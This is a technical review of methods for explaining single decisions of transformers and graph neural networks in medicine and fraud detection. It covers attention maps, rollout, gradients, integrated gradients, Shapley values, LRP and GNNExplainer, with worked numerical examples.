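# Explaining the Decisions of Transformers and Graph Neural Networks in Medicine and Other High-Stakes Settings

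## Transformers, graph neural networks and the task of explaining one decision

Transformers and graph neural networks are two types of artificial neural network. A transformer works on a sequence of pieces, such as the words of a clinical note or the small squares of a scan. A graph neural network works on objects joined by links, such as the atoms of a molecule or the accounts in a payment network. Both learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical parameters, and no engineer writes down the rule that leads from input to answer. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to work out why models produce the outputs they do. Some of this research describes how a model behaves in general, while a decision-specific explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output for a single input.

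A breast MRI model from September 2026 can serve as the example. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, trained a transformer to sort scans of a single breast into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. They had 1,022 scans and kept 116 of them for testing. On those the model gave the right label 57% of the time. It did best on the malignant class, with an AUROC of 0.81, which means that a randomly chosen malignant scan received a higher malignancy score than a randomly chosen other scan about 81% of the time. When the model labelled a scan malignant it was right in 77% of cases, but it found only 53% of the malignant scans. (The model was a test bed for explanation methods, and its makers did not try to optimise it.)

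Suppose a model labels a scan malignant. The radiologist has to decide whether to order a biopsy, and wants to know what in the scan points to cancer. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a case study of another clinical tool, supports this. It reports that clinicians wanted something to compare with their own judgement, although the developers had assumed they wanted a technical account of the model's inner workings. The developers responded by marking the parts of a recording that carried higher risk, so that clinicians could watch them again.

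The patient has other concerns. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2025) mapped the stakeholders of a real intensive-care tool that predicts length of stay, and listed correctness and fairness as what patients need from it. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) adds that designers who build explanations around the clinician can easily leave the patient with none. A developer looking at the same malignant label wants to find faults, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists debugging, feature selection and better training data among the uses of explanations during development. Regulators, who enforce duties such as those in the EU's AI Act, look beyond a single scan, and in the workshops behind *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) they asked about bias and about the subgroups of patients for whom a model performs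 badly.

An explanation of a single decision can directly help the radiologist and the developer. It is much less useful to the regulator, because an explanation of one scan cannot show how often the model fails in, for example, younger patients. It also does not settle the patient's main worry, which is whether the lesion is malignant, because it only explains why the model labelled it "malignant".

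### How a transformer reaches an output

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or fragments of words. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the design to images by cutting each image into square patches and treating each patch as a token. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The model turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the version called ViT-Base, and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The model also uses an extra token, the classification token, which corresponds to no patch and whose final vector is passed to the classifier.

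Each layer then lets the tokens exchange information. The layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair. Stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

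where d_k is the length of a key. The division keeps the scores from growing too large for training to work well. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that sum to one: scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each token's new content is the average of all the values under those weights. An attention weight is thus the share with which one token draws on another.

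A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, and another learned matrix combines their results. The layer adds the combined result to the token's old vector, which is called a residual connection. A small network then processes each token separately, and the layer adds that result too. ViT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it computes about 5.6 million attention weights for the 197 tokens of one image.

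The breast MRI model stacks two transformers. Its design comes from *Medical Slice Transformer* by Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2024), who used volumes of 32 slices, each 224 × 224 pixels. The first transformer condenses each slice image into one vector. The second, which has only one layer, processes the slice vectors together with its own classification token, and a final linear layer converts that token's output into a score for each class. Müller-Franzes and colleagues used the design to detect breast cancer on MRI (AUROC 0.94), separate malignant from benign lung nodules on CT (0.95) and find torn menisci in the knee (0.85).

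Little in the transformer architecture is specific to images. Proteins written as strings of amino acids and bank customers' sequences of card payments are also rows of tokens. Drug researchers use transformers to analyze the proteins, and fraud analysts use them to analyze the payments.

### How a graph neural network reaches an output

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecule, atoms are nodes and bonds are edges. In a payment network, accounts are nodes and transfers are edges. Each node starts with a vector of its features, such as an atom's chemical element or an account's age.

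The central step is message passing, in which each node updates itself from its neighbours. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Learning*, give a common form of it:

$$h_v^{\mathrm{new}}=\sigma\!\Big(W\Big(h_v+\sum_{u\in N(v)}\frac{h_u}{c_{uv}}\Big)\Big)$$

Here h_v is the vector of node v before the step, the left-hand side is its vector afterwards, and N(v) is the set of v's neighbours. W is a matrix that the network learns separately for each layer, c_uv is a scaling factor that limits the size of the sum, and σ is a simple non-linear function. The step adds a scaled sum of the neighbours' vectors to the node's old vector, multiplies the total by W, and applies σ. Graph attention networks, a variant, replace the fixed factor with learned weights, so that some neighbours count for more.

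The order of the neighbours does not affect the sum, and all nodes share the same matrix, so one trained network can handle graphs of any size. After k rounds, a node's vector contains information from everything within k steps of it (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*). If the decision concerns a single node, such as whether an account is fraudulent, the classifier uses that node's final vector. If it concerns the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic, a readout step first combines all the node vectors into one, for instance by adding them up.

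Bahi reports uses that include predicting whether a molecule inhibits bacterial growth, analyzing brain networks and health records, and detecting financial fraud. Xia and colleagues describe predicting disease with a graph that links patients who have similar symptoms. Published results are an imperfect guide to practice here because, according to Bahi, the architectures at the top of public leaderboards are seldom deployed.

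### Why a single decision resists explanation

From a transformer's first layer onward, the vector at each patch's position contains information from every other patch, and each further layer mixes these vectors again. An attention weight in a late layer therefore connects two mixtures of patches rather than two individual parts of the scan. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, found strong mixing in BERT, a language model, although the original word usually remained the largest single contributor at its own position. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) reported less mixing in BERT after counting the residual connections, which carry each token's old vector forward, and the normalisation steps. The measured amount of mixing depends partly on which components are included.

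Brunner and colleagues also proved that attention weights are not unique. A head's output is a product AT, where A holds the attention weights and T has one row per token. The rank of T, which is the number of linearly independent rows, cannot exceed the head's dimension. If there are more tokens than that, some rows are combinations of others, so there are non-zero matrices Ã with ÃT = 0. The weights A + Ã then produce the same output as A. Requiring the weights to stay positive and sum to one removes only one more degree of freedom. In ViT-Base, with 197 tokens and a head dimension of 64, each token's weights can therefore shift in at least 132 independent directions without changing the output. The model does compute one particular A, but a large weight in it does not prove that the corresponding token influenced the output.

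In image transformers, some patch tokens, mostly in uniform background, develop vectors far larger than the rest and receive a great deal of attention. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, tested how much information these outlier tokens hold. They took single tokens from the image model DINOv2 and trained a simple classifier on each kind, using the ImageNet collection of photographs. Accuracy was 85.6% with the classification token, 84.5% with an outlier token and 73.3% with the token for a patch in the centre of the image. The outlier tokens therefore stored information about the whole image, not just their own patch of background. An attention heatmap that highlights one of them may correctly show where the information is stored, but it would mislead anyone who concluded that the background was the reason for the label.

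Not all vision transformers produce such tokens. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, re-tested earlier reports and confirmed the tokens in several model families, including in small models, but found none in the original DINO or the base-size DINOv2. In one larger DINOv2 model, they saw bright spots in the attention map where the vectors were not unusually large. A rule for reading one model's attention maps may therefore fail on another model in the same family.

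Features also interact in both architectures. Suppose a malignancy score rises by 0.8 when a lesion has both an irregular outline and rapid uptake of contrast agent, but does not change when it has only one. Attributing half of the 0.8 to the outline is a reasonable convention, but the model's arithmetic does not determine that split. An image divided into 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ subsets of patches, far too many to check directly.

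Graphs are harder to explain because one decision can depend on many nodes, and the number of edge subsets to consider doubles with each added edge. If every node has ten new neighbours at each step, a decision about one node after three layers can depend on 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 others. A molecule with 30 edges has 2³⁰ edge subsets, roughly a billion, and any of them might be the one that mattered. Testing a thousand subsets per second would take about 12 days for this molecule and about 37 million years for one with 60 edges.

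The reason for a graph neural network's prediction may lie in how nodes are connected rather than in any single node. For example, five accounts with ordinary balances and histories might pass the same sum around in a circle. The circle is suspicious, but a score for each account's features would miss it. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, notes that researchers developed explanation methods specific to graphs because graphs combine feature information with topological structure. These methods commonly return an explanatory subgraph, a set of nodes and edges offered as the reason for the prediction.

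### Faithful, plausible, sufficient, necessary

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computed, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept confusing these two properties. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model. They consider this possibly the worst case, since the judge acts on reasons that the model never used.

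The breast scan can illustrate both failures. A heatmap that highlights the lesion looks like good evidence, but if masking the lesion barely changes the malignancy score, the model was relying on something else, and the heatmap was plausible but unfaithful. Poolpol and colleagues describe this possibility and also the reverse, in which an explanation may be faithful but clinically uninformative because the model relies on a confounder. Suppose that most malignant training scans came from one cancer centre whose scanner leaves a faint band along the edge of the image. The band is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the condition of interest. If the model relies on the band, a heatmap that highlights it would be faithful. It would give the radiologist no information about this patient's breast, but it would be useful to the developer.

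People cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it because, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. An explanation that improves users' decisions is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, yet the highlights have no connection to the model's computation.

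An explanation can be tested against the model for sufficiency and necessity. It is sufficient if keeping only the highlighted part of the input preserves the prediction, and necessary if removing that part changes the prediction. If a scan shows two lesions and either one alone would lead the model to predict "malignant", each lesion is sufficient but neither is necessary, because the prediction stays the same when only one is masked. A heatmap that highlighted just one of them would therefore fail a removal test, even though that lesion is enough to produce the prediction. The whole scan is always sufficient, so sufficiency is informative only when the highlighted part is small.

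All such tests rely on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three in the methods they surveyed: models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, and the parts of an input contribute independently. The example of outline and contrast uptake violates the last assumption. They concluded that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable and that researchers should measure degrees of it for particular models, tasks or regions of the input. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because different tests can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

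### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's list of the properties that make a system trustworthy, which includes validity, reliability, safety, security, accountability, transparency, explainability, privacy and fairness. A system can be explainable and still lack several of the other properties.

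An explanation can make people trust a model more without making the model more trustworthy. Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians saw explainability as a way to justify their clinical decisions. A plausible heatmap serves that purpose whether or not it is faithful to the model. The breast MRI model mislabelled 47% of the malignant test scans, and adding a persuasive heatmap to each scan would not change that error rate.

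The more useful aim is appropriate reliance, which means following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Hummel and colleagues describe the case that matters most for their intensive-care tool, in which the model predicts a short remaining stay for a very ill patient and the unit needs the bed. The doctor on duty then has to notice that the prediction is wrong.

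## How explanations of a transformer's decision are calculated

Explanations of a transformer's decision are usually post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure calculates them after the prediction. Most consist of feature attributions, which are scores meant to measure how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A saliency map shows these scores over an image. Some procedures use only the model's attention weights, some use derivatives of its output, and others treat the model as a black box and run it many times on altered inputs. Let x be the input, divided into features x₁ to x_d, and let f_c(x) be the model's score for class c, such as "malignant".

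### Attention weights and attention rollout

The simplest explanation map reuses attention weights that the model has already computed. For an image transformer, this usually means averaging the attention heads in the last layer and colouring each patch by the weight the classification token gives it. Poolpol and colleagues, whose breast MRI model stacks two transformers, also scaled each slice's map by the attention that the slice received in the second transformer.

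A token's contribution to the score depends on both its attention weight and its value vector, but an attention map shows only the weights. Suppose the malignancy score depends on two tokens with attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2. With an attention weight of 1, the value vector of token 1 would add 0.1 to the score and that of token 2 would add 3.0. Their actual contributions are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.60. An attention map would highlight token 1, although token 2 contributes 7.5 times as much.

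In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) make this objection and add that attention maps ignore every other kind of layer. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that language models store factual knowledge in the small networks that process each token separately, which attention maps do not cover.

A map of the last layer also ignores all the mixing that happened earlier. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced, traces the weights back to the original tokens. Because of the residual connection, a layer's new vectors are roughly (W + I) times the old ones, where W is the attention matrix and I is the identity matrix. Halving this sum makes each row add up to one. Rollout then multiplies the matrices of all L layers:

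$$\hat A_\ell=\tfrac12 W_\ell+\tfrac12 I,\qquad \mathrm{Rollout}=\hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1$$

Each entry in the rollout matrix sums the contributions of every path between an input token and a top-layer token. For example, suppose that in both layers of a two-layer model, the classification token gives one patch a weight of 0.6 and itself 0.4, while the patch attends only to itself. Averaging these weights with the identity matrix gives the classification token a weight of 0.3 on the patch and 0.7 on itself. One path reaches the patch in the upper layer and contributes 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, and another reaches it in the lower layer and contributes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the patch's rollout score is 0.51.

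The calculation assumes that information mixes in proportion to the attention weights alone. It still leaves out the value vectors, so it would not correct the ranking in the two-token example. It also gives the residual connection half the weight in every layer, whatever the model does, and usually treats all heads as equally important. Abnar and Zuidema themselves urged caution because of these simplifications. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" only for propagation as rollout defines it, and makes no claim about how the model's internal vectors evolve.

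Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the largest flow that can reach each input token. The computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout, and few studies use it.

Rollout suits only some transformers. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reports that rollout is undefined for the Swin transformer, a widely used image model that restricts attention to small windows. In models that generate text, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, which biases rollout towards the start of the sequence. When *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model that takes images, large artefacts appeared at the last two image patches.

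### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The gradient ∂f_c/∂x_i is the rate at which the class score f_c changes when feature x_i changes slightly. One backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training, computes the gradient for every feature. A basic saliency map shows the absolute value of each feature's gradient. A variant multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, which gives the feature's exact contribution if the model is linear.

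Transformers are far from linear, and a gradient describes a model's behavior only near the given input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x receives no credit for the output even though it is the only feature. For the same reason, a lesion could receive little credit if it is so conspicuous that the malignancy score has levelled off.

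Grad-CAM applies gradients to a late layer instead of the input. Its inventors designed it for convolutional networks, an older type of image model that slides learned filters across the picture and produces a grid of responses for each filter. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write it as

$$M_c(i,j)=\max\!\Big(0,\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big),\qquad \alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

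where A^k is the grid for filter k and Z is the number of positions in it. The weight α is the average gradient over the grid, so a filter counts for more if stronger responses would raise the score for class c. The formula then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a coarse map, which software stretches to the size of the image. Its values rank regions but do not add up to the score.

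A transformer has no such filters, so researchers have adapted Grad-CAM in at least two ways. Poolpol and colleagues followed work that arranges the patch tokens by their positions in the image and treats each component of the token vectors as a filter. Achtibat and colleagues used Chefer and colleagues' adaptation, which weights the last layer's attention map by its gradient. The "Grad-CAM" results that two papers report for a transformer may therefore come from different calculations.

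Averaging the gradients can also hide evidence. Suppose one component has the value 2 at two patches, with a gradient of +1 at one patch and −1 at the other. The average gradient is zero, so the component contributes nothing to the map. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each value by its own gradient, which gives contributions of +2 and −2.

### Gradient-weighted attention

Combining attention with gradients corrects the error in the two-token example. The score there is 0.1 times the first attention weight plus 3.0 times the second, so its gradients with respect to the two weights are 0.1 and 3.0. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives the true contributions, 0.08 and 0.60.

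Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, do this in every layer:

$$\bar A=\mathrm{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A\odot A)^+\big],\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$$

Here ∇A is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, the plus sign sets negative products to zero, and the mean is over the heads. R starts as the identity matrix and accumulates the result layer by layer. The row of R for the classification token gives one score per patch or word. The 2020 version of the method has the same structure but replaces the attention weights with relevance scores from layer-wise relevance propagation.

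In a real model, later layers make the relation between weights and score nonlinear, so the products are only local approximations. The method also deletes negative values, so the map cannot show clinically relevant counter-evidence, such as a smooth lesion edge that lowers the malignancy score. Achtibat and colleagues criticise the method for this omission.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with flat regions by adding up gradients along a whole path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, a reference input such as a black image, to the actual input:

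$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the one-feature example with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 − 0 gives 1, which is the full change in the output.

The attributions always add up to f_c(x) − f_c(x′), the difference between the input's score and the baseline's, so each attribution is a share of that difference. This property is called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. They advise users to test the arithmetic by checking the total, which takes little computation, and to add steps if it is off.

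"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" demonstrates integrated gradients on a network (not a transformer) that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions, and were positive around the edges and negative in the interiors. The paper interprets this as a sign that the network was responding to the boundaries of lesions.

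The method is appealing partly because it satisfies a set of axioms. For example, two networks that compute the same function always receive the same attributions, and features that play identical roles with identical values receive equal scores. The original paper argued that only the straight path satisfies these and a few similar axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it gives stricter sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies, though none of these results determines which baseline to use.

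### Shapley values, SHAP and LIME

Another approach is to remove parts of the input and run the model again. Its simplest form, leave-one-out or occlusion, scores each feature by the drop in output when that feature alone is removed. This fails when features are redundant. For example, if either of two lesions is enough for a malignant label, removing one doesn't change the output, so both score zero.

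Shapley values avoid this by considering every combination. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the features are the players, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

N is the set of all d features. The formula amounts to adding the features one at a time, measuring how much adding feature i changes the output, and averaging that change over all possible orders.

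Take a breast scan with the irregular outline and rapid contrast uptake of the earlier example, which add 0.8 to the score together and nothing alone, and with the scanner's faint band at the edge. Without any of the three the score is 0. The band alone gives 0.1, as do band and outline together. Band and uptake give 0.4, and all three give 0.9. Three features can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Outline adds | Uptake adds | Band adds |
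|---|---|---|---|
| outline, uptake, band | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| outline, band, uptake | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| uptake, outline, band | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| uptake, band, outline | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| band, outline, uptake | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| band, uptake, outline | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.30** | **0.45** | **0.15** |

The values add up to 0.9, the full rise in the score. Uptake has a higher value than outline because it also raises the score in combination with the band.

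Shapley values divide joint effects by a fairness rule, and the result does not show how the features combined. Without the band, outline and uptake would receive 0.4 each because the model needs both. Two lesions that could each raise the score to 0.8 alone would also receive 0.4 each. Integrated gradients can divide the same output differently. If a model returns the smaller of two numbers, and the inputs are 1 and 3 with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give the first input all the credit, whereas Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

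An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of features, which is impossible for the 196 patches of an ordinary image transformer. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), in which Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, offers ways to estimate the values. The paper's starting point is that six existing methods all explain a prediction with the same simple formula:

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

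where z_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, runs the model on many subsets and fits this formula to the outputs by weighted regression. It gives the largest weights to subsets that keep almost everything or almost nothing. With all subsets the fit returns the exact Shapley values, and with a sample it returns an estimate.

LIME fits the same kind of formula with different weights. It creates altered copies of the input by switching features off, records the model's output for each, and looks for a simple model g that matches these outputs near the original:

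$$\min_g\ \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f_c(x_z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here x_z is the altered copy, π_x(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω penalises complicated formulas so that only a few features keep non-zero coefficients. Each coefficient estimates how the output changes, on average, when its feature is present rather than absent in copies near the original. The coefficients need not add up to the prediction. LIME assumes that the model is roughly linear in a region whose size the user sets. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that an important feature can have a coefficient of zero if the model's output is flat throughout that region.

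KernelSHAP and LIME need no access to a model's internals, so a hospital could apply them to a product whose vendor keeps the network secret. However, they take a lot of computing time because they run the model repeatedly. *AtMan* puts the number of runs for one explanation of a large language model at several hundred thousand.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score for one class and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer in turn. The amounts are called relevance, and the guiding principle is conservation:

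$$\sum_i R_i^{(\ell-1)}=\sum_j R_j^{(\ell)}=f_c(x)$$

The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevance that reaches the patches or words should add up to the score. In a layer that computes weighted sums, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{\sum_k x_kw_{kj}+\varepsilon}\,R_j$$

If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The small number ε, which takes the sign of the sum it is added to, guards against division by nearly zero. Without it, inputs that contributed 3 and −2.9 to a unit with relevance 1 would receive 30 and −29. These still add up to 1, so conservation does not guarantee sensible individual scores. Chefer and colleagues encountered this problem at the residual connections of transformers and added a normalisation step to control it.

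Attention is harder to handle because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. When an attention weight multiplies a value, AttnLRP, developed by Achtibat and colleagues, splits the relevance of their product equally between them, as Shapley values with a baseline of zero would. In the two-token example, token 1's relevance of 0.08 splits into 0.04 for its attention weight and 0.04 for its value vector, and token 2's 0.60 splits into 0.30 and 0.30. AttnLRP then propagates the weights' shares back through the softmax to the queries and keys. An earlier method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes the full 0.08 and 0.60 through the value vectors, so unlike AttnLRP, it cannot credit a word for directing attention elsewhere.

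For the softmax, AttnLRP uses

$$R_i^{\mathrm{in}}=z_i\Big(R_i^{\mathrm{out}}-s_i\sum_j R_j^{\mathrm{out}}\Big)$$

where z_i is a raw attention score and s_i the weight that the softmax makes of it. Relevance can drain away at this step. A softmax over N equal scores of zero still gives every token a weight of 1/N, and AttnLRP assigns the part of the output that no input explains to a hidden constant. The books balance only if that constant counts. At the normalisation layers, which rescale each token's vector, AttnLRP passes relevance through unchanged, because a straightforward linear approximation there would lose nearly all of it.

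The whole calculation takes little more computation than an ordinary backward pass, while even the simplest removal method needs one run of the model per token. In image transformers, the basic rule produces noisy maps, so Achtibat and colleagues use a variant that favours positive contributions, and users have to tune how strongly it does so.

LRP's output also depends on how a programmer arranged the arithmetic. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes 2 × 3 first, splitting relevance equally at each multiplication gives 2, 3 and 4 scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 3 × 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any one of the three numbers to zero would reduce the result from 24 to 0.

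"LRP" on a transformer can also mean several procedures. Early versions skipped the small networks that process each token, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). *Revisiting LRP* notes that existing versions violate conservation because they ignore the vectors that encode position. Nishankar and colleagues extended AttnLRP in the obvious way to five image transformers that merge patches between stages, and found that the relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times over. The faulty maps still highlighted the right objects, so the error was visible only when the scores were added up.

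### Maps for one class and maps for every class

Raw attention and rollout are class-agnostic, meaning that their maps do not depend on which class is being explained. A radiologist who asked for the evidence for "malignant" and then for "benign" would get the same map both times. The map may show which parts of the scan the model used, but it cannot show why the model scored one label higher than another. Methods that start from f_c, including Grad-CAM, gradient-weighted attention, integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME and LRP, are class-specific by construction.

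A method whose formula includes the class can still produce similar maps for different classes. Chefer and colleagues observed in 2020 that many gradient methods produce nearly the same map for every class, because the most eye-catching regions of the image dominate. Users can check for this by comparing the map for the predicted class with the map for a class that the model rejected.

To compare the two types fairly, Poolpol and colleagues made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by averaging each method's maps over the three breast MRI classes. They used absolute gradients so that evidence for one class would not cancel evidence against another.

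### Choices that change the explanation

Even with a class-specific method, the user must specify exactly which output to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues explained the probability of the top class in their image example, whereas Achtibat and colleagues explained the raw score, before softmax converts it into a probability. Suppose a patch adds 2 to the raw scores for both "malignant" and "benign". Its contribution to the malignant score is 2, but its contribution to the difference between the two scores is 0. A radiologist deciding whether to order a biopsy probably cares more about the difference.

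The baseline matters just as much. Sarpong and Commey take the model x₁ × x₂ with both inputs equal to 1. Integrated gradients assign ½ to each input when the baseline is (0, 0), but 0 to the first and 1 to the second when it is (1, 0). Both results are correct, because each divides the change in output from a different baseline.

The usual black baseline can hide findings on medical images. The formula multiplies by x_i − x_i′, so a black pixel always scores zero. Air from a collapsed lung looks dark on a chest X-ray, and the darkest part of the finding could never be highlighted. Software often sets the baseline to zeros, so many users do not know what theirs looks like. Rescaling scans to an average intensity of zero, as Poolpol and colleagues did, makes an all-zero image uniformly grey. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding vector, though it corresponds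 to no actual word. Some versions of SHAP average over many baselines drawn from the data. LRP has no explicit baseline, but Nishankar and colleagues cite work showing that its rules imply one.

The user must also choose what counts as one feature. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 features if each pixel counts as one, and 196 if each patch does. With integrated gradients, the user can add up the attributions of the pixels in a patch to get the attribution of the patch. The Shapley value of a merged feature, however, need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. In the worked example, outline and uptake together receive 0.75 and the band receives 0.15. If outline and uptake are merged into a single feature called "lesion", the lesion receives 0.80 and the band 0.10. The band, which is the shortcut, now looks a third less important although the model has not changed. A similar problem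 arises in patient records, where one disease may appear under a single diagnosis code or be spread over five.

A network cannot simply take an input with parts missing, so every removal method needs a way to handle the gap. Poolpol and colleagues tested their maps in four ways. They replaced patches with an extremely dark value, an extremely bright one, or the lowest intensity in the scan, and they also blocked patches inside the attention calculation so that the model worked without them. The extreme values lay outside the range of any test scan, so they produced images unlike any the model had learned from. In text, Abnar and Zuidema replaced words with a token that stands for an unknown word.

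To remove a feature from a patient record, an explanation method can replace its value with values from patients in general or from patients who share the remaining features. Suppose a model outputs 1 for patients with a diabetes code and 0 for everyone else, ignoring prescriptions, and that 10% of patients have the code and exactly these patients take metformin. For a patient with both, using values from patients in general gives the diabetes code a Shapley value of 0.9 and metformin 0. Using values from similar patients gives each of them 0.45, because the prescription implies the diagnosis. Sarpong and Commey report that specialists disagree about which method to use. The first creates combinations that no patient has, such as diabetes without metformin in this example, while the second gives credit to a drug that the model ignores.

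## How explanations of a graph network's decision are calculated

A ranking of node features can miss the reason for a graph network's decision, as in the earlier example of accounts that pass money in a circle. In a smaller version with four accounts, A pays B, B pays C, and C pays A, while A also receives a salary from D, an employer. A graph neural network labels A as fraudulent because of the circle.

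A short formula can stand in for the trained network:

$$z=6\,w_{AB}\,w_{BC}\,w_{CA}-w_{DA}-3,\qquad P(\text{fraud})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Each w is 1 if the graph contains that transfer and 0 if it does not. The product comes from message passing. A signal that leaves A returns only after three rounds, and each edge on the way multiplies the signal by that edge's weight. With all four edges, z is 2 and the probability of fraud is 0.88. If any edge of the circle is missing, the other two contribute nothing. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) gives cycles like this one as a reason that adding up separate contributions fails on graphs.

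The explanatory subgraph here is the three transfers that form the circle. If the network has k rounds of message passing, the search can exclude everything more than k steps from A.

### GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer looks for the subgraph G_S that has the highest mutual information with the network's prediction Y:

$$\max_{G_S}\; \mathrm{MI}(Y,G_S)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S)$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fifty-fifty prediction and 0 for a certain one. The trained network is fixed, so H(Y) is constant. Maximising the difference therefore means finding the subgraph, within a size limit, on which the network is least uncertain. According to *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022), this objective captures sufficiency.

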